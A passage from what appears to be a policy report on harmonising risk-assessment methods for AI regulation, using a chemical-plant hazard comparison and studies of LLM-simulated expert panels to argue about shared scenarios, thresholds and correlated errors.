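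The European Commission has contracted for its own risk models, scenarios and thresholds. These could reduce disagreement about scope, structure and baseline, as long as the Commission publishes them in enough detail for companies to enter their own test results. The thresholds could matter even more, because the Code lets companies decide how much risk to accept. A contractor can work out what a given limit would mean in practice, but choosing the limit is a political decision. The Commission would also need to know how much its results depend on which contractor built the model, which it could test by having two contractors model the same scenario separately.

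Lauridsen and colleagues similarly recommended that anyone who wants to harmonise methods first run a comparison like theirs. For AI, several teams could analyse one system under the same confidentiality terms, first with their own assumptions and then with common ones. The difference between the two rounds would show which choices a standard needs to settle.

### The case against a single method

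Critics of harmonisation warn that if every company and regulator uses the same scenarios, model and data, they will all miss the same things, and their agreement will look like confirmation. In terms of the earlier formula, a standard method reduces each team's own error but may increase the shared error, which comparing results can't detect.

In the ammonia exercise, the team with the extreme estimate for the truck's unloading arm was the only one to estimate separately how often a truck would move while still connected. Requiring every team to use the published failure rate would have removed the outlier and cut the spread from 14,000-fold to 40-fold. But the smaller spread wouldn't have shown whether the team's guess was far too high or the published rate left out the most common cause of failure.

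LLM panels make this danger worse because many analysts could use the same few models. Lorenz and Fritz measured how much simulated experts' estimates varied with the expert's profile and with the language model used. Before discussion, estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points between profiles on the same model, and by 4.8 between models given the same profile. After discussion, the difference between profiles fell to 0.5 points, while the difference between models hardly changed, at 4.4. A panel based on one model can therefore reach near-unanimity on a different estimate from a panel based on another model.

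Different models can also share errors. Both LLM panels gave a middle estimate of about 65 millimetres for how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea by 2050 under strong warming, while human specialists had given 120. If the specialists are right, checking the result with a second model would have made the mistake look more credible.

Teams can answer the critics by sharing a scenario, a unit of harm, a baseline and a format for recording assumptions, while still using different causal models, data and experts. The seven chemical teams searched for hazards with different methods and all found the main ones, which is stronger evidence than if they had all used the same checklist. Variety isn't much use when teams are answering different questions. The different pipe lengths revealed no blind spot and only made real disagreements harder to find.

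This reply works less well for the list of scenarios, since a team that answers only the shared questions will never report a danger that nobody asked about. A regulator could address this by requiring each company to analyse the common scenarios and also submit several of its own, which would be candidates for the next edition of the common list. The regulator would also have to make sure that outliers are examined. If one company's analyst gets a result 100 times higher than everyone else's, the regulator should ask which cause that analyst included and the others didn't before averaging the results.
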